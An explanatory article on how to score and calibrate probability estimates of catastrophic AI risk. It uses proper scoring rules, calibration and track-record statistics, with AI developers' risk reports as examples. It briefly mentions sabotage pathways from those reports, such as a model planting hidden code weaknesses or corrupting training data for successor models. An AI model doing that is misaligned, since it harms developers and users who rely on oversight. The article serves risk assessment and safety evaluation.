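# Scoring and calibrating confidence in decisions about AI risk

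## What it means for a stated risk to be calibrated

AI developers estimate how likely their models are to contribute to a catastrophe, often with a phrase such as "very low", and use the estimate when deciding whether to release a model. Calibration is one of the main standards researchers use to judge such estimates. A forecaster is calibrated if stated probabilities match how often events happen, so that about 20% of the events given a 20% chance occur. Meteorologists can check their rain forecasts this way within days, but AI developers cannot wait for a catastrophe to find out whether "very low" was right.

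Suppose a developer must decide whether to release a new model, and its staff put the risk of catastrophe at "very low". Anthropic used this wording in February 2026 in its *Risk Report* (2026), which rated four kinds of catastrophic risk, mainly for the company's model Claude Opus 4.6. The report rated the risk from automated research and development "very low". It rated sabotage by the model, and help with known types of chemical or biological weapon, "very low but not negligible", and help with novel weapons "low risk, but with substantial uncertainty". The summary table gives no numbers for these ratings. From them, the company concluded that its development and deployment of AI so far passed a cost-benefit test for society.

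Other people act on such ratings too. In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a commentary on the policy behind the report, Zvi Mowshowitz notes that the company's chief executive and board are among those who can veto big advances in capability. Outside evaluators also form their own view. For its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, the nonprofit METR assessed the risk from AI agents inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. METR (2026) agreed with Anthropic's "very low" rating for automated research but found the company's evidence inadequate to establish it. Regulators have an interest too, since California's frontier AI law, SB 53, sets its own thresholds for what counts as a catastrophic risk.

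### Reading "very low" as a probability

A person who calls a risk very low has a rough number in mind, or at least behaves as if they do. *Deep and shallow uncertainty in messaging climate change* (Cooke, 2014) describes the classic way to find this number, which goes back to Frank Ramsey in the 1920s and Leonard Savage in the 1950s. An interviewer offers someone a choice between two lotteries. One pays $10,000 if France wins the next football World Cup and $100 otherwise, and the other pays the same sums based on whether the United States wins. Someone who prefers the first lottery thinks France is more likely to win. The interviewer then replaces the American team with a draw from a thousand numbered tickets and changes the number of winning tickets until the person has no preference between the lotteries. The share of winning tickets at that point is the person's probability that France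 will win.

By the same method, a staff member who would rather bet on one ticket in a thousand than on a catastrophe puts the probability of the catastrophe below 0.1%. But the method assumes that the larger prize is worth more than the smaller one whatever happens, and money may be worth nothing after a large enough catastrophe. The lottery can therefore only be a thought experiment for the worst outcomes, though it still gives the phrase a numerical meaning.

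When a risk is stated without a number, readers supply their own. Philip Tetlock, a psychologist who has run forecasting tournaments for decades, told a Harvard Kennedy School (2026) panel that experts use "a distinct possibility" for anything from a 20% to an 80% chance. He added that prominent experts have little reason to be more exact, since a number can't raise their status but can lower it if it proves wrong. Ratings of AI risk have the same weakness. In June 2026 Anthropic corrected an error in the summary of a document on two new models, Claude Mythos 5 and Claude Fable 5. The summary had rated their alignment risk (roughly, the risk that a model acts on harmful aims of its own) as "low", while the body of the document rated it "very low". In August the company reassessed the risk and raised its rating for misalignment from "very low" to "low" after recent cybersecurity incidents,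 Axios reported in *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026). An outsider cannot tell from those words whether the estimated chance doubled or grew a hundredfold.

Risks stated in words also can't be added up. Anthropic's February report describes eight pathways by which sabotage could lead to catastrophe. If each had a 1% chance, the chance of at least one would be between 1% and 8%, depending on how much the pathways overlap, but no such range can be calculated from eight phrases. Cooke makes a similar complaint about a climate report whose main conclusion rested on six statements, each with "high confidence" or better. If each had an 80% chance of being true, the chance that all six were true could be anything from 0 to 80%.

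### Calibration and discrimination

Calibration can be judged only over a set of forecasts. A forecaster who gives rain a 60% chance on a day that stays dry has not necessarily made a mistake. Höltgen (2026), in *A Unifying Perspective on Probabilities as Model Predictions*, therefore defines a set of forecasts as calibrated when the stated probabilities add up to the number of events that occur. The more common and stricter version requires a match at each stated probability, so that about 60 of 100 events given 60% occur, and about 90 of 100 given 90%. The table shows three invented forecasters over the same 100 days, 30 of which were rainy.

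| Forecaster | Stated chance of rain | Days | Days with rain | Observed frequency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 30% | 100 | 30 | 30% |
| B | 10% | 60 | 6 | 10% |
| B | 50% | 30 | 15 | 50% |
| B | 90% | 10 | 9 | 90% |
| C | 40% | 70 | 0 | 0% |
| C | 60% | 30 | 30 | 100% |

A and B are both perfectly calibrated. But A just gives the base rate every morning, 30%, because it rains on 30% of days, so nobody can learn from A which days will be wet. B can partly tell the days apart. This ability is called discrimination, and it means how far a forecaster gives higher probabilities to events that happen than to events that do not. (Tetlock and many other researchers call it "resolution".) C discriminates perfectly, with a higher figure for every wet day than for any dry one. But C is very badly calibrated, because it never rains when C says 40% and always rains when C says 60%.

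Höltgen uses the choice of whether to carry an umbrella to show how forecasts feed into decisions. Carrying one on a dry day costs 1 point, getting caught in the rain without one costs 3, and the other combinations cost nothing. The best rule is then to carry the umbrella whenever the chance of rain is above 25%. Apply that rule to the table:

- With A's forecasts, a person carries the umbrella every day and loses 70 points.
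- With B's, the person leaves it at home on the 60 days at 10%, gets wet on 6 of them, carries it for nothing on 16 other days, and loses 34.
- With C's, the person never sees a figure below 40%, carries the umbrella every day and loses 70, exactly as with A.

C's perfect discrimination is worth nothing to someone who takes the figures at face value. The figures also imply a total loss of 54, which is wrong. A's and B's forecasts give the correct totals in advance, and Höltgen proves that this holds in general if the forecasts are calibrated on each group of events that matter equally to the user. Someone who had kept C's old forecasts could compare them with the results and learn to read "40%" as "never", but people who read ratings of catastrophic AI risk have no such results to compare with the forecasts.

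The umbrella rule also applies to releasing a model, though the stakes are different. If a developer thinks a release that ends in catastrophe would be 999 times as bad as holding back a safe model, it should hold back whenever the chance of catastrophe is above 1 in 1,000. One staff member may use "very low" to mean 1 in 100, which is above that threshold, and another may use it to mean 1 in 10,000, which is below it.

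Real forecasts also show that the better calibrated of two forecasts can be the worse one overall. *Does a Structural Model Add Anything to the Closing Price?* (2026) compares a statistical model of Italian football matches with the betting market. The model's probabilities needed almost no correction, while the market's were slightly underconfident, but the market forecast better because it separated likely results from unlikely ones more sharply. A forecast that always repeated the base rate was almost perfectly calibrated but nearly useless for telling one match from another. *On a conjectured sharpness principle for probabilistic forecasting with calibration* (2009) credits Gneiting, Balabdaoui and Raftery with the rule that forecasts should first be calibrated, and that the best calibrated forecasts are those that concentrate their probability most on particular outcomes.

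A developer could be in A's position without knowing it. If it rated every model's risk "very low" and catastrophes were in fact very rare, its ratings would be calibrated but would not help anyone identify the one dangerous model. Calibration also depends on which forecasts are assessed together. Staff who made 99 forecasts about product delays and one about a catastrophe could be well calibrated over the hundred and badly wrong about the catastrophe. Höltgen therefore asks for calibration within groups of equal importance.

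### Questions, track records and conditional forecasts

To check a forecast, someone first has to turn it into a question with a definite answer. A forecasting question names an event and a date. Its resolution criteria are the rules, fixed beforehand, for deciding whether the event happened. The question resolves when someone judges the known outcome against those criteria. A rough example is "Will an AI model help to cause an incident that kills at least 1,000 people before 2031, according to a government inquiry?"

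Anthropic's statement on sabotage falls some way short of that. It concerns catastrophic outcomes that the misaligned actions of Claude Opus 4.6 "substantially enabled", and it sets no date. Anthropic uses "catastrophic risk" in its plain meaning, for harms such as existential threats or the destabilisation of global systems. Two people could agree on every fact about a future disaster and still disagree about whether the statement covered it. Cooke calls this kind of doubt "shallow uncertainty" because it comes from undefined terms and careful drafting can remove it.

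A forecaster's track record consists of their scores on questions that have resolved. These scores, defined in the next section, reward both calibration and discrimination. Höltgen's results suggest how long the record must be. If a forecaster's probabilities were on average 20 percentage points too high across a large body of questions, the error would look smaller than 5 points in at most about a tenth of random samples of 200 questions. A developer that publishes four ratings every three to six months, as Anthropic planned to, would need between 12 and 25 years to produce 200. Even then, the record is evidence about new questions only if they resemble the old ones.

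Superforecasters are generalists whom researchers selected for high accuracy in earlier forecasting tournaments, mostly on geopolitical questions. Tetlock attributes their success to habits more than inside knowledge. They think in probabilities, update on new evidence and commit to specific numbers. Their records cover questions that resolved fairly soon, so we need a further argument to trust them equally about an AI catastrophe decades away.

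The most useful forecast for a developer with a finished model is a conditional one, which gives the probability of an event if some other event or decision occurs. To choose well, the company needs both the chance of a catastrophe if it releases the model and the chance if it does not. Anthropic's report includes this kind of comparison as "marginal" risk, the risk that its systems add to what other developers' systems already pose.

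### Risk and deep uncertainty

A developer that calls a risk "very low" has already judged its probability, so it cannot cite deep uncertainty as a reason not to say roughly what the number is. Deep uncertainty now means a situation in which the parties do not know, or cannot agree on, the right model, the probabilities or the list of possible outcomes. AI risk fits that description fairly well, and some people doubt that probabilities apply to it at all. Anthropic concedes in its own safety policy that one actor's idea of good risk assessment may differ greatly from another's. There are decision rules for such situations, and some use a range of probabilities instead of one. The economist Frank Knight, in *Risk, Uncertainty, and Profit* (1921), distinguished risk, which one can measure by dividing the outcomes into equally probable cases, as with dice, from uncertainty, which cannot be measured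 objectively. Later writers used the distinction as a reason for not giving numbers, above all on climate change. Cooke traces the phrase "deep uncertainty" to Senate testimony by the climate scientist Stephen Schneider in 2003, and argues that its users misread Knight, who was willing to call his two categories "objective" and "subjective" probability. Knight even suggested judging a businessman's uncertain decisions by looking at all the decisions he had made, which is close to the modern idea of a track record.

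### Why claims about AI risk are hard to test

Stated AI risks are hard to check for calibration in the ordinary way because the event is rare or has never happened, the time horizon is long, and the decision itself changes the outcome.

A stated risk of AI catastrophe is hard to check against past cases because there are none to count. Höltgen gives the contrasting example of Angelina Jolie, whose doctors told her she had an 87% risk of breast cancer, presumably because they had data on many women with the same gene mutation. Doctors who grouped patients differently might have given another figure, but they too would have had patients to count. A record without catastrophes is also weak evidence that a small stated risk is accurate. Suppose a developer puts the risk from each release at 0.1% when it is really 1%. If the releases are independent, the chance of getting through 100 of them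 without a catastrophe is still about 37%, so the error could easily go unnoticed for a very long time.

The long horizon means that results come too late to correct anyone. The pathways in Anthropic's February report include hidden weaknesses that a model plants in code for later models to exploit, and corrupted training data that changes the behaviour of its successors. In either case the harm would come from a different model, perhaps years later, and investigators would have to trace it back. The ratings stay current for a much shorter time. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) for August was already mainly about Claude Mythos 5 and an unreleased "Model 2".

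The third difficulty is that the forecasters, or the people they advise, can change what happens. Cooke cannot use lotteries to measure his own probability of cleaning out his cellar next week, because a $1,000,000 prize would make him clean it. A developer has similar control over its models. Anthropic considers catastrophic sabotage very unlikely where models are unreliable at complex work and people check what they do, and highly plausible where models work like senior technical staff with very little oversight. It also expects that a handful of clearly detected sabotage attempts could lead it to withdraw a model from important uses or monitor it more closely. So a warning of high risk may prompt safeguards that prevent the event, and the warning will then look exaggerated.

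Conditional forecasts handle part of this because they state the decision, but they resolve only if the condition comes true. According to Axios, Anthropic does not plan to release Model 2. Unless that changes, a forecast of what would happen after its release cannot be scored. Marginal risk has the same problem even for models that the company does release, because it compares what happened with what would have happened if the company had held them back.

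## How proper scoring rules reward honest probabilities

A bad scoring formula makes a track record less reliable, because it gives forecasters a reason to state something other than what they believe. Brier (1950), in *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability*, wrote that the scoring systems of the day tempted weather forecasters into "playing the system", since it was often easier to work out which forecast would score well than to predict the weather. He proposed a score that removes this temptation, because a forecaster gets the best expected result by reporting their true probability. Statisticians call a scoring rule with this property proper.

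### The Brier score and the log score

Write p for the probability that a forecaster states, and let y be 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not. The Brier score for one question is

(p − y)²

and the overall score is the average over all questions, with lower being better. Someone who says 70% scores 0.09 if the event happens and 0.49 if it does not. (Brier himself added the squared errors for "rain" and "no rain", which doubles every figure, and some authors still do this.)

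The log score is the natural logarithm of the probability given to what happened:

ln p if the event happens, ln(1 − p) if it does not

The log score is never above zero, and closer to zero is better. Dropping the minus sign turns it into a penalty, which for a 70% forecast is 0.36 if the event happens and 1.20 if it does not. Waghmare and Ziegel (2025) report in *Proper scoring rules for estimation and forecast evaluation* that the forecasting site Good Judgment Open uses the Brier score and its rival Metaculus uses the log score.

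The proof that the Brier score is proper takes one line of algebra. Suppose a forecaster believes the probability is q but reports p. The event then happens with probability q, as far as the forecaster can tell, and the expected score is

q(1 − p)² + (1 − q)p² = (p − q)² + q(1 − q)

The forecaster can't change the last term. The term before it is zero if p equals q and positive otherwise, so honesty gives the lowest expected score. For the log score, the expected penalty is

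−q ln p − (1 − q) ln(1 − p)

and its slope as p changes is (p − q) / (p(1 − p)). The slope is negative when p is below q and positive when p is above q, so the penalty is again lowest at p = q. Both rules are in fact "strictly" proper, which means that every dishonest report does worse than the honest one. The argument assumes a forecaster who cares only about the expected score, and whether real people behave that way is a question for experiments.

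### Rules that reward exaggeration

The absolute error, |p − y|, looks just as reasonable as the squared error but is not proper. Its expected value is

q(1 − p) + (1 − q)p = q + (1 − 2q)p

Under absolute error, the expected penalty is a straight line in the reported probability p, so the best report is always at one end of the scale. Someone who believes a risk is 10% expects a penalty of 0.18 for reporting 10% and 0.10 for reporting zero. Someone who believes it is 70% should report 100%. *Algorithmic Bayesian Epistemology* (2024) identifies the same fault in a rule that rewards forecasters with the probability they gave to what happened, which is equivalent to absolute error. A company that scored its risk staff this way would reward them for reporting a probability of zero for every risk they believed was below 50%.

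An improper scoring rule can strongly reward overconfidence in practice. In *Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation*, Gneiting and Raftery (2005) took 16,015 two-day forecasts of air pressure over the Pacific Northwest, each based on five runs of a weather model. The five runs agreed too closely, which made the forecasts overconfident, and the typical error was 1.55 times the typical spread. They multiplied the spread by various factors to see which would score best. Under four proper rules, the best factor was between 1.62 and 2.41, which would widen the forecasts. Under an improper rule that scores a forecast in proportion to the probability density at the actual value, the best factor was 0.05, which would make the forecasts twenty times narrower.

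Seismologists have ranked real earthquake forecasting models with an improper rule called the "parimutuel gambling score". It treats forecasts as competing bets, and a model gains when it gave the outcome more probability than the average competitor did. Serafini, Naylor and colleagues proved in *Ranking earthquake forecasts using proper scoring rules* (2021) that the rule is proper when exactly two models compete and improper with three or more, because a forecaster can then raise a model's expected score by moving its probability away from the competitors' average when that average is wrong. The rule can also favor the wrong model when researchers score each model separately against a common reference. In one calculation, 10,000 map cells each had a 0.1% chance of an earthquake and the reference model gave 0.5%. A model with the correct probability had less than a 0.01% chance of clearly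 beating a rival that gave a third of that probability, while the rival had a 33% chance of clearly beating the correct model. The Brier and log scores avoid this problem because they depend only on a forecaster's own forecast and the outcome.

Adjusting a proper rule can also make it improper. Weather services often report "skill scores", which give a forecaster's improvement over a reference forecast as a share of the largest possible improvement. According to Gneiting and Raftery, these scores are generally improper, although the gain from gaming a skill score based on the Brier score becomes negligible as the number of forecasts grows.

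### Why every proper rule comes from a convex function

There are infinitely many proper rules, and one kind of graph describes them all. If the score is treated as a reward, so that higher is better, the expected reward for any fixed report is a straight line when plotted against the forecaster's belief q. This is because it is a weighted average of the reward if the event happens and the reward if it does not. When the lines for all possible reports are drawn on one graph, the line for the honest report is the highest at each belief under a proper rule. The best expected reward, G(q), is therefore the upper edge of all these lines, which is always convex, meaning that it never bends downwards.

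The construction also works in reverse. Take any convex function G, with slope G′, and pay the forecaster

G(p) + (1 − p)G′(p) if the event happens, G(p) − pG′(p) if it does not

If a forecaster believes the probability is q, the expected reward for reporting p is the height at q of the line tangent to a convex curve at p. A convex curve never falls below its tangent lines, so no report has a higher expected reward than the honest one, q. The function −p(1 − p) produces the Brier score, and p ln p + (1 − p) ln(1 − p) produces the log score.

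Waghmare and Ziegel credit John McCarthy with the first clear statement of propriety. McCarthy also characterised the proper rules for a finite list of outcomes in 1956. Leonard Savage developed the idea in 1971 as part of his theory of subjective probability, and Gneiting and Raftery extended it to forecasts of almost any kind.

In the picture, the expected loss from a wrong report is the gap between the curve and the line, so errors are penalized most where the curve bends most sharply. The Brier curve bends equally everywhere, while the log curve bends more sharply towards 0 and 1. If part of the curve is straight, a forecaster can misreport along that part without lowering their expected score, and the rule is proper but not strictly proper.

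### Calibration and discrimination inside the Brier score

The Brier score mixes several qualities into one number, and the meteorologist Allan Murphy showed in 1973 how to separate them:

Brier score = calibration error − discrimination + base-rate uncertainty

Suppose a forecaster gives 50 events a 10% chance, and 10 of them happen. The forecaster gives another 50 events a 70% chance, and 30 of them happen. Overall, 40% of the events happen.

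- The calibration error is the average squared gap between the stated probability and the observed frequency. The frequencies are 20% and 60%, so both gaps are 10 points, and the error is 0.1² = 0.01.
- Discrimination is the average squared gap between each group's frequency and the overall 40%. Both gaps are 20 points, which gives 0.2² = 0.04.
- Base-rate uncertainty is 0.4 × 0.6 = 0.24, the score of someone who says 40% every time.

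The total is 0.01 − 0.04 + 0.24 = 0.21. If the forecaster had said 20% and 60% instead, the calibration error would have been zero and the score would have been 0.20.

The same method applies to the three rain forecasters from the previous section, who all face a base-rate uncertainty of 0.21. A, who always says 30%, has no calibration error and no discrimination, so A scores 0.21. B is calibrated and has a discrimination of 0.072, so B scores 0.138. C discriminates perfectly (0.21) but has a calibration error of 0.16, so C scores 0.16.

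Real forecasts show similar trade-offs. *Evaluating Probabilistic Classifiers* (Dimitriadis, Gneiting and colleagues, 2023) compared four sets of one-day forecasts of solar flares in 2016 and 2017. The base-rate uncertainty for these forecasts was 0.211.

| Forecaster | Calibration error | Discrimination | Brier score | Log penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration | 0.006 | 0.073 | 0.144 | 0.449 |
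| Royal Observatory of Belgium | 0.014 | 0.053 | 0.172 | 0.515 |
| Korean Space Weather Agency | 0.007 | 0.035 | 0.184 | infinite |
| Trinity College Dublin | 0.034 | 0.052 | 0.193 | 0.587 |

The Korean agency was much better calibrated than Trinity College Dublin but worse at telling active days from quiet ones, and its Brier score was slightly better. It came last on the log score, with an infinite penalty, because it had given zero probability to at least one outcome that then occurred. Measuring calibration separately from the ability to tell active days from quiet ones requires grouping forecasts with similar probabilities, and the choice of groups can change the result. Dimitriadis and colleagues therefore let an algorithm choose the groups, assuming that events never become less frequent as the stated probability rises.

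For rare events, base-rate uncertainty is tiny, so almost everyone gets an excellent Brier score. If an event happens once in 1,000 cases, someone who always says "impossible" scores 0.001. That would be a very good score for a trained forecaster on ordinary political questions, but here it takes no skill.

### How the scores treat small risks

The Brier score barely penalizes mistakes about small probabilities, even when they are large in relative terms. In each row of this table, the forecaster understates the true risk by a factor of ten, and each penalty is how much worse the expected score is than for an honest report.

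| True risk | Reported risk | Extra Brier penalty | Extra log penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1% | 0.0081 | 0.14 |
| 1% | 0.1% | 0.000081 | 0.014 |
| 0.1% | 0.01% | 0.00000081 | 0.0014 |

With each step down the table, the Brier penalty shrinks a hundredfold and the log penalty only tenfold. The Brier penalty depends on the absolute gap between the stated and true probabilities. The gap between 1% and 0.1% is 0.9 percentage points, so mistaking one for the other carries the same Brier penalty as giving a fair coin a 50.9% chance of heads.

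An error of this size could change the conclusion of a safety case, which is a structured argument that a system is safe enough to use. For the earlier developer with a threshold of 0.1%, a catastrophic release is 999 times as bad as holding back a safe model. If the staff report a 0.1% risk when the true risk is 1%, the developer can justify the release. Releasing the model then has an expected loss of about 10 units (1% of 999), compared with about 1 unit for holding it back. The error makes the expected loss about ten times as large but adds less than one ten-thousandth to the expected Brier score.

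The Brier score also treats overestimates and underestimates of the same size alike, as *Contrasting Probabilistic Scoring Rules* (2011) notes. Serafini and colleagues point out that a forecast of zero therefore has a better expected score than any forecast more than twice the true risk. If the true risk is 1%, for example, a forecast of zero has a better expected score than a forecast of 3%. Their main example uses a risk of 0.1%, roughly the estimated chance of a strong earthquake near the Italian city of L'Aquila in the days before one struck in 2009. After the earthquake, a forecast of 0.1% would have scored 0.998, and a forecast of zero would have scored 1, which is only slightly worse.

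*The problem with the Brier score* concludes that the score encourages forecasters too much towards tiny or zero probabilities. This is wrong for forecasters who know the true risk, since they still do best by reporting it. But the complaint is fair when someone has to choose between two imperfect forecasts, as is usually the case. The log score is then closer to what a safety team would want. If the true risk is 1%, the expected log penalty is higher than for reporting 1% by 0.009 for a forecast of 3%, by 0.014 for 0.1%, and by an infinite amount for zero.

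Under the log score, one surprise can dominate a whole record. Suppose Ana and Ben each answer 100 questions. On 99 of them the true chance is 70%, and Ana says 70% while Ben says 60%. The last question asks about a rare accident. Ana gives it 0.1% and Ben gives it 1%, and it happens. On the log score, Ana can expect to gain about 2.1 points on Ben over the 99 ordinary questions, but she loses 2.3 on the accident and ends up behind. On the Brier score, she can expect to gain 0.99 on the ordinary questions and loses only 0.018 on the accident.

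Some people think the log score is too sensitive at very low probabilities. Dimitriadis and colleagues quote the economist Reinhard Selten, who rejected the idea that giving zero probability to something extremely improbable is "an unforgivable sin" if it then happens. Selten also objected to taking small differences between small probabilities very seriously. Taking them seriously seems right for catastrophic risks, since they may determine whether a developer releases a model. *Algorithmic Bayesian Epistemology* also recommends the log score to anyone who needs to distinguish very low probabilities from extremely low ones. But a ranking that depends on one accident may reflect luck, and it takes many forecasts to rule that out.

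Capping the log score's penalty makes the score improper, meaning that honest reports no longer always get the best expected score. *AlphaBet* (2026), which describes a method for training language models to forecast, proves this for a version that treats any probability below 0.1% as 0.1%. With that floor, anyone who believes a risk is below about 0.27% gets the best expected score by reporting zero. The cap keeps the extra penalty small if the event happens, and reporting zero avoids a small penalty each time it does not. Ratings such as "very low" might fall in this range.

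### Choosing a rule means choosing which errors matter

Forecaster C has a better Brier score than forecaster A (0.16 against 0.21), but the umbrella carrier, who has a single threshold of 25%, did equally well with either. Their Brier scores differ because the score averages over people with every possible threshold.

Suppose a user acts whenever the forecast p is above a threshold t. The user loses 2t by acting needlessly and 2(1 − t) by failing to act when the event happens. At t = 0.25 these losses are 0.5 and 1.5, the same one-to-three ratio as in the umbrella example. Adding up the losses of users whose thresholds are spread evenly from 0 to 1 gives the Brier score. If the event does not happen, everyone with a threshold below p has acted needlessly, and the integral of 2t from 0 to p is p². If the event does happen, everyone with a threshold above p has failed to act, and the integral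 of 2(1 − t) from p to 1 is (1 − p)². *A User-Focused Approach to Evaluating Probabilistic and Categorical Forecasts* (2023) sets out this derivation and adds that weighting each threshold by 1 / (2t(1 − t)), instead of equally, gives the log score.

The statistician Mark Schervish proved in 1989 that, under mild technical conditions, every proper rule for yes-or-no events is a weighted mixture of such decisions. *Information, Divergence and Risk for Binary Experiments* (2009) traces the idea back to a 1966 paper by Shuford and colleagues. So anyone who picks a scoring rule is also picking how much each decision counts. The Brier score gives thresholds between 10% and 50% about 44 times as much total weight as thresholds between 0.1% and 1%, while the log score gives the two ranges roughly equal weight. The Brier score's weighting explains the tiny penalty in the table above. If the truth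 is 1% and the report is 0.1%, only users with thresholds between those figures make a worse decision, and under the Brier score they are 0.9% of all users.

Judging forecasts at a single threshold would hide even more. *Every pooling rule has its world* (Tammet, Järv and Draheim, 2026) compares formulas for combining two people's probabilities. When the two people report 30% and 80%, the combined figure ranges from 55% to 86% depending on the formula, but four of the formulas lead to the same decision at a threshold of 50%.

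A better option is to choose the weights deliberately. *Proper Scoring Rules for Agentic Uncertainty Quantification* (2026) does this for AI agents that estimate their own chance of completing a task. Changing the weights can penalize overconfidence more heavily, and the rule stays strictly proper as long as every range of thresholds keeps some weight. *Aligning Evaluation with Clinical Priorities* (2025) builds on the same idea for medicine. An AI developer could put most of the weight on thresholds between, say, 1 in 10,000 and 1 in 100. The developer would have to state how bad it thinks a catastrophe is compared with a delay, and should do so before the results are in.

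The choice of proper rule doesn't affect who wins if one forecaster does better at every threshold. Dimitriadis and colleagues found that the American solar flare forecasts beat the Korean ones at every threshold. But the Dublin forecasts were better than the Korean ones at thresholds up to about 30% and worse above 50%, so which is better depends on the threshold at which the user acts. More data would not settle such cases, because different proper rules can rank imperfect forecasters differently even with an infinite number of forecasts, as Waghmare and Ziegel note.

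### Scoring quantiles and intervals

Many forecasts are about a quantity, such as the number of serious AI incidents next year. A forecaster might give a quantile, which is a value that the outcome has a stated chance of falling below. If their 90% quantile is 60 incidents, they see a 90% chance of fewer than 60. A proper penalty for this quantile is 0.9 times the number of incidents by which the outcome exceeds 60, or 0.1 times the number by which it falls short. For the median, both rates are 0.5, so the penalty is half the absolute error. Absolute error is therefore a good rule for medians, but it doesn't reward honest probabilities. The median of a yes-or-no outcome, scored as 1 or 0, is itself 1 or 0 unless the chance is exactly 50%, so forecasters score best by reporting 1 or 0 instead of the probability they believe.

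Two quantiles make an interval. Gneiting and Raftery recommend the interval score, which charges for the width of the interval and adds a penalty if the outcome falls outside:

width + (2 / α) × distance outside the interval

Here α is the probability that the forecaster leaves outside the interval, split equally between the two sides. For an 80% interval, α is 0.2, so each unit by which the outcome misses the interval adds 10 to the penalty. If a forecaster's 80% interval is 20 to 60 incidents and 45 occur, the penalty is the interval's width, 40. If 70 occur, it is 40 + 10 × 10 = 140. A forecaster who gave a narrower 80% interval of 35 to 50 would get a penalty of 15 if 45 incidents occurred, but 15 + 10 × 20 = 215 if 70 did.

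Forecasters who give a range also get the best expected score by reporting honest limits. Raising the upper limit by one incident always adds 1 point to the penalty, but it also removes 10 points if the outcome is above the original limit. This lowers the expected penalty only while the forecaster sees more than a 10% chance of an outcome above the limit, so the best upper limit leaves a 10% chance above it. By the same reasoning, the best lower limit leaves a 10% chance below it.

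Counting how often intervals contain the outcome is not enough to judge a forecasting method. Gneiting and Raftery simulated 100,000 forecasts with each of three methods for making 95% intervals, and all three contained the outcome about 95% of the time. The average widths were 3.79, 4.00 and 5.45, and the average penalties were 10.64, 9.55 and 16.09 respectively, where lower is better. The method with the narrowest intervals had a higher penalty than the second method because it shrank its intervals to a single point just when the outcome was most uncertain.

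A forecaster can also give a whole probability distribution. The usual score for this is the continuous ranked probability score, which adds up the Brier scores for every question of the form "will the outcome be at most this much?" *Of Quantiles and Expectiles* (2015) shows that adding up the scores for all the quantiles gives the same result. No proper score can adequately check the extreme tail of a distribution. Waghmare and Ziegel cite a proof that, for any distribution, there is another with almost the same expected score and a different tail. Someone who forecasts the death toll from AI accidents could therefore be badly wrong about the worst cases with almost no loss in expected score.

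## What a record of scored forecasts can prove

A track record can show that one estimate of a rare risk is better than another, but only after a very large number of cases. The simplest record to analyse is one in which nothing has gone wrong. Suppose a developer releases n models, and each has the same independent chance p of causing a catastrophe. The chance of no catastrophe at all is (1 − p)ⁿ. The largest p that would still leave a 5% chance of such a clean record satisfies

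(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

After n trials without an event, the 95% upper bound on the risk is about 3/n, which statisticians call the rule of three. If the true risk were above that bound, a clean record would have had less than a 5% chance. The bound is the value of p that solves (1 − p)^n = 0.05. Since ln(0.05) is about −3 and ln(1 − p) is close to −p when p is small, p is about 3/n.

Ruling out a risk of 1% therefore takes about 300 clean releases, or 50 years for a developer that releases six models a year. Ruling out 0.1% takes about 3,000 releases, or 500 years at the same rate. The rule also treats all releases as alike, but a long clean record with weak models is poor evidence about a much stronger one.

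### Telling 0.3% from 1.5%

For example, two rival estimates of the chance of a catastrophe in any one year are 0.3% and 1.5%. (Both figures come from a forecasting study described in a later section.) The likelihood ratio measures how well a record distinguishes between them. It is the probability of the record under one estimate divided by its probability under the other.

A quiet year is slightly more probable under the lower estimate, by a factor of 0.997 / 0.985, or 1.012. A year with a catastrophe is five times as probable under the higher one. Taking logarithms turns these factors into amounts that add up from year to year: 0.0121 towards the lower estimate for each quiet year, and 1.609 towards the higher for each catastrophe. The average yearly gain for the correct estimate is then

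0.997 × 0.0121 − 0.003 × 1.609 = 0.0072 if 0.3% is right

0.015 × 1.609 − 0.985 × 0.0121 = 0.0122 if 1.5% is right

Odds of 20 to 1 correspond to a total of ln 20, or about 3.0. Reaching that total takes an average of roughly 410 years if the lower estimate is right and 245 years if the higher one is.

Ten years without a catastrophe favor the lower estimate by only 1.13 to 1. About 250 such years in a row would favor it by 20 to 1, but even at a risk of 0.3% a year, a catastrophe is slightly more likely than not in that time, and each one cancels about 130 catastrophe-free years of evidence. Evidence for the higher estimate could accumulate much faster, since two catastrophes in quick succession would favor it by almost 25 to 1.

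### Pooling different risks

Scoring the same two forecasters on 100 risks, such as dam failures, refinery explosions and bank collapses, would cut the wait from 410 years to about four if they also disagreed by a factor of five on each.

This works only if the events are independent. If the 100 risks fell into ten groups, and all the events in a group happened together or not at all, the record would provide only as much evidence as ten independent risks, and the wait would be 41 years. Pooling also assumes that a forecaster makes the same kind of error on every topic. In *The Well-Calibrated Bayesian*, the statistician Dawid discusses a forecaster who estimates unrelated quantities, such as the height of the Eiffel Tower and the freezing point of mercury, and thinks each true value is equally likely to be above or below the estimate. If that were right and the quantities were independent,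 the chance that at least 80 of 100 true values would be above the estimates is less than one in a billion. Dawid reports that an earlier writer, Harrison, concluded from such cases that the forecasts are related simply because one person made them.

There is some evidence for errors of this sort. *Calibration* (Foster and Vohra, 2011) quotes Tetlock's summary of ten-year forecasts made between 1985 and 2005. "Boomsters" gave a 65% probability to rosy scenarios that came true 15% of the time, and "doomsters" gave 70% to bleak scenarios that came true 12% of the time. Both groups made the same mistake across financial markets and world politics, so a pooled record would have exposed it. But an estimate of AI risk can also be wrong for reasons specific to AI, such as a mistaken view of how fast models improve, and no number of forecasts about dams would reveal such a mistake.

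### Calibration without knowledge

Even a very long record may not show that the forecaster knew anything. Dawid's 1982 test for an endless series of daily rain forecasts uses the stricter kind of calibration, which requires rain to fall as often as forecast at each stated probability. Dawid proved that forecasters who obey the laws of probability and learn each outcome before the next forecast must be certain that they will pass in the long run. He saw this as a problem for the theory, because such forecasters would have to dismiss any evidence that they were badly calibrated. A forecaster's own confidence in being calibrated is therefore very weak evidence of calibration.

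Passing the test is also weak evidence. If a forecaster's method is deterministic, an opponent who knows it and controls the weather can work out each forecast in advance, then make it rain whenever the stated chance of rain is below 50% and keep it dry otherwise. It then rains after every forecast of 40% and stays dry after every forecast of 60%. Oakes (1985) proved that no forecaster of Dawid's kind can be calibrated on every possible sequence. But Foster and Vohra (1998), in *Asymptotic Calibration*, showed that a forecaster can still pass the test by choosing forecasts partly at random. With the right random method, the stated probabilities come as close as one likes to the observed frequencies, whatever the weather does and however little the forecaster knows about it.

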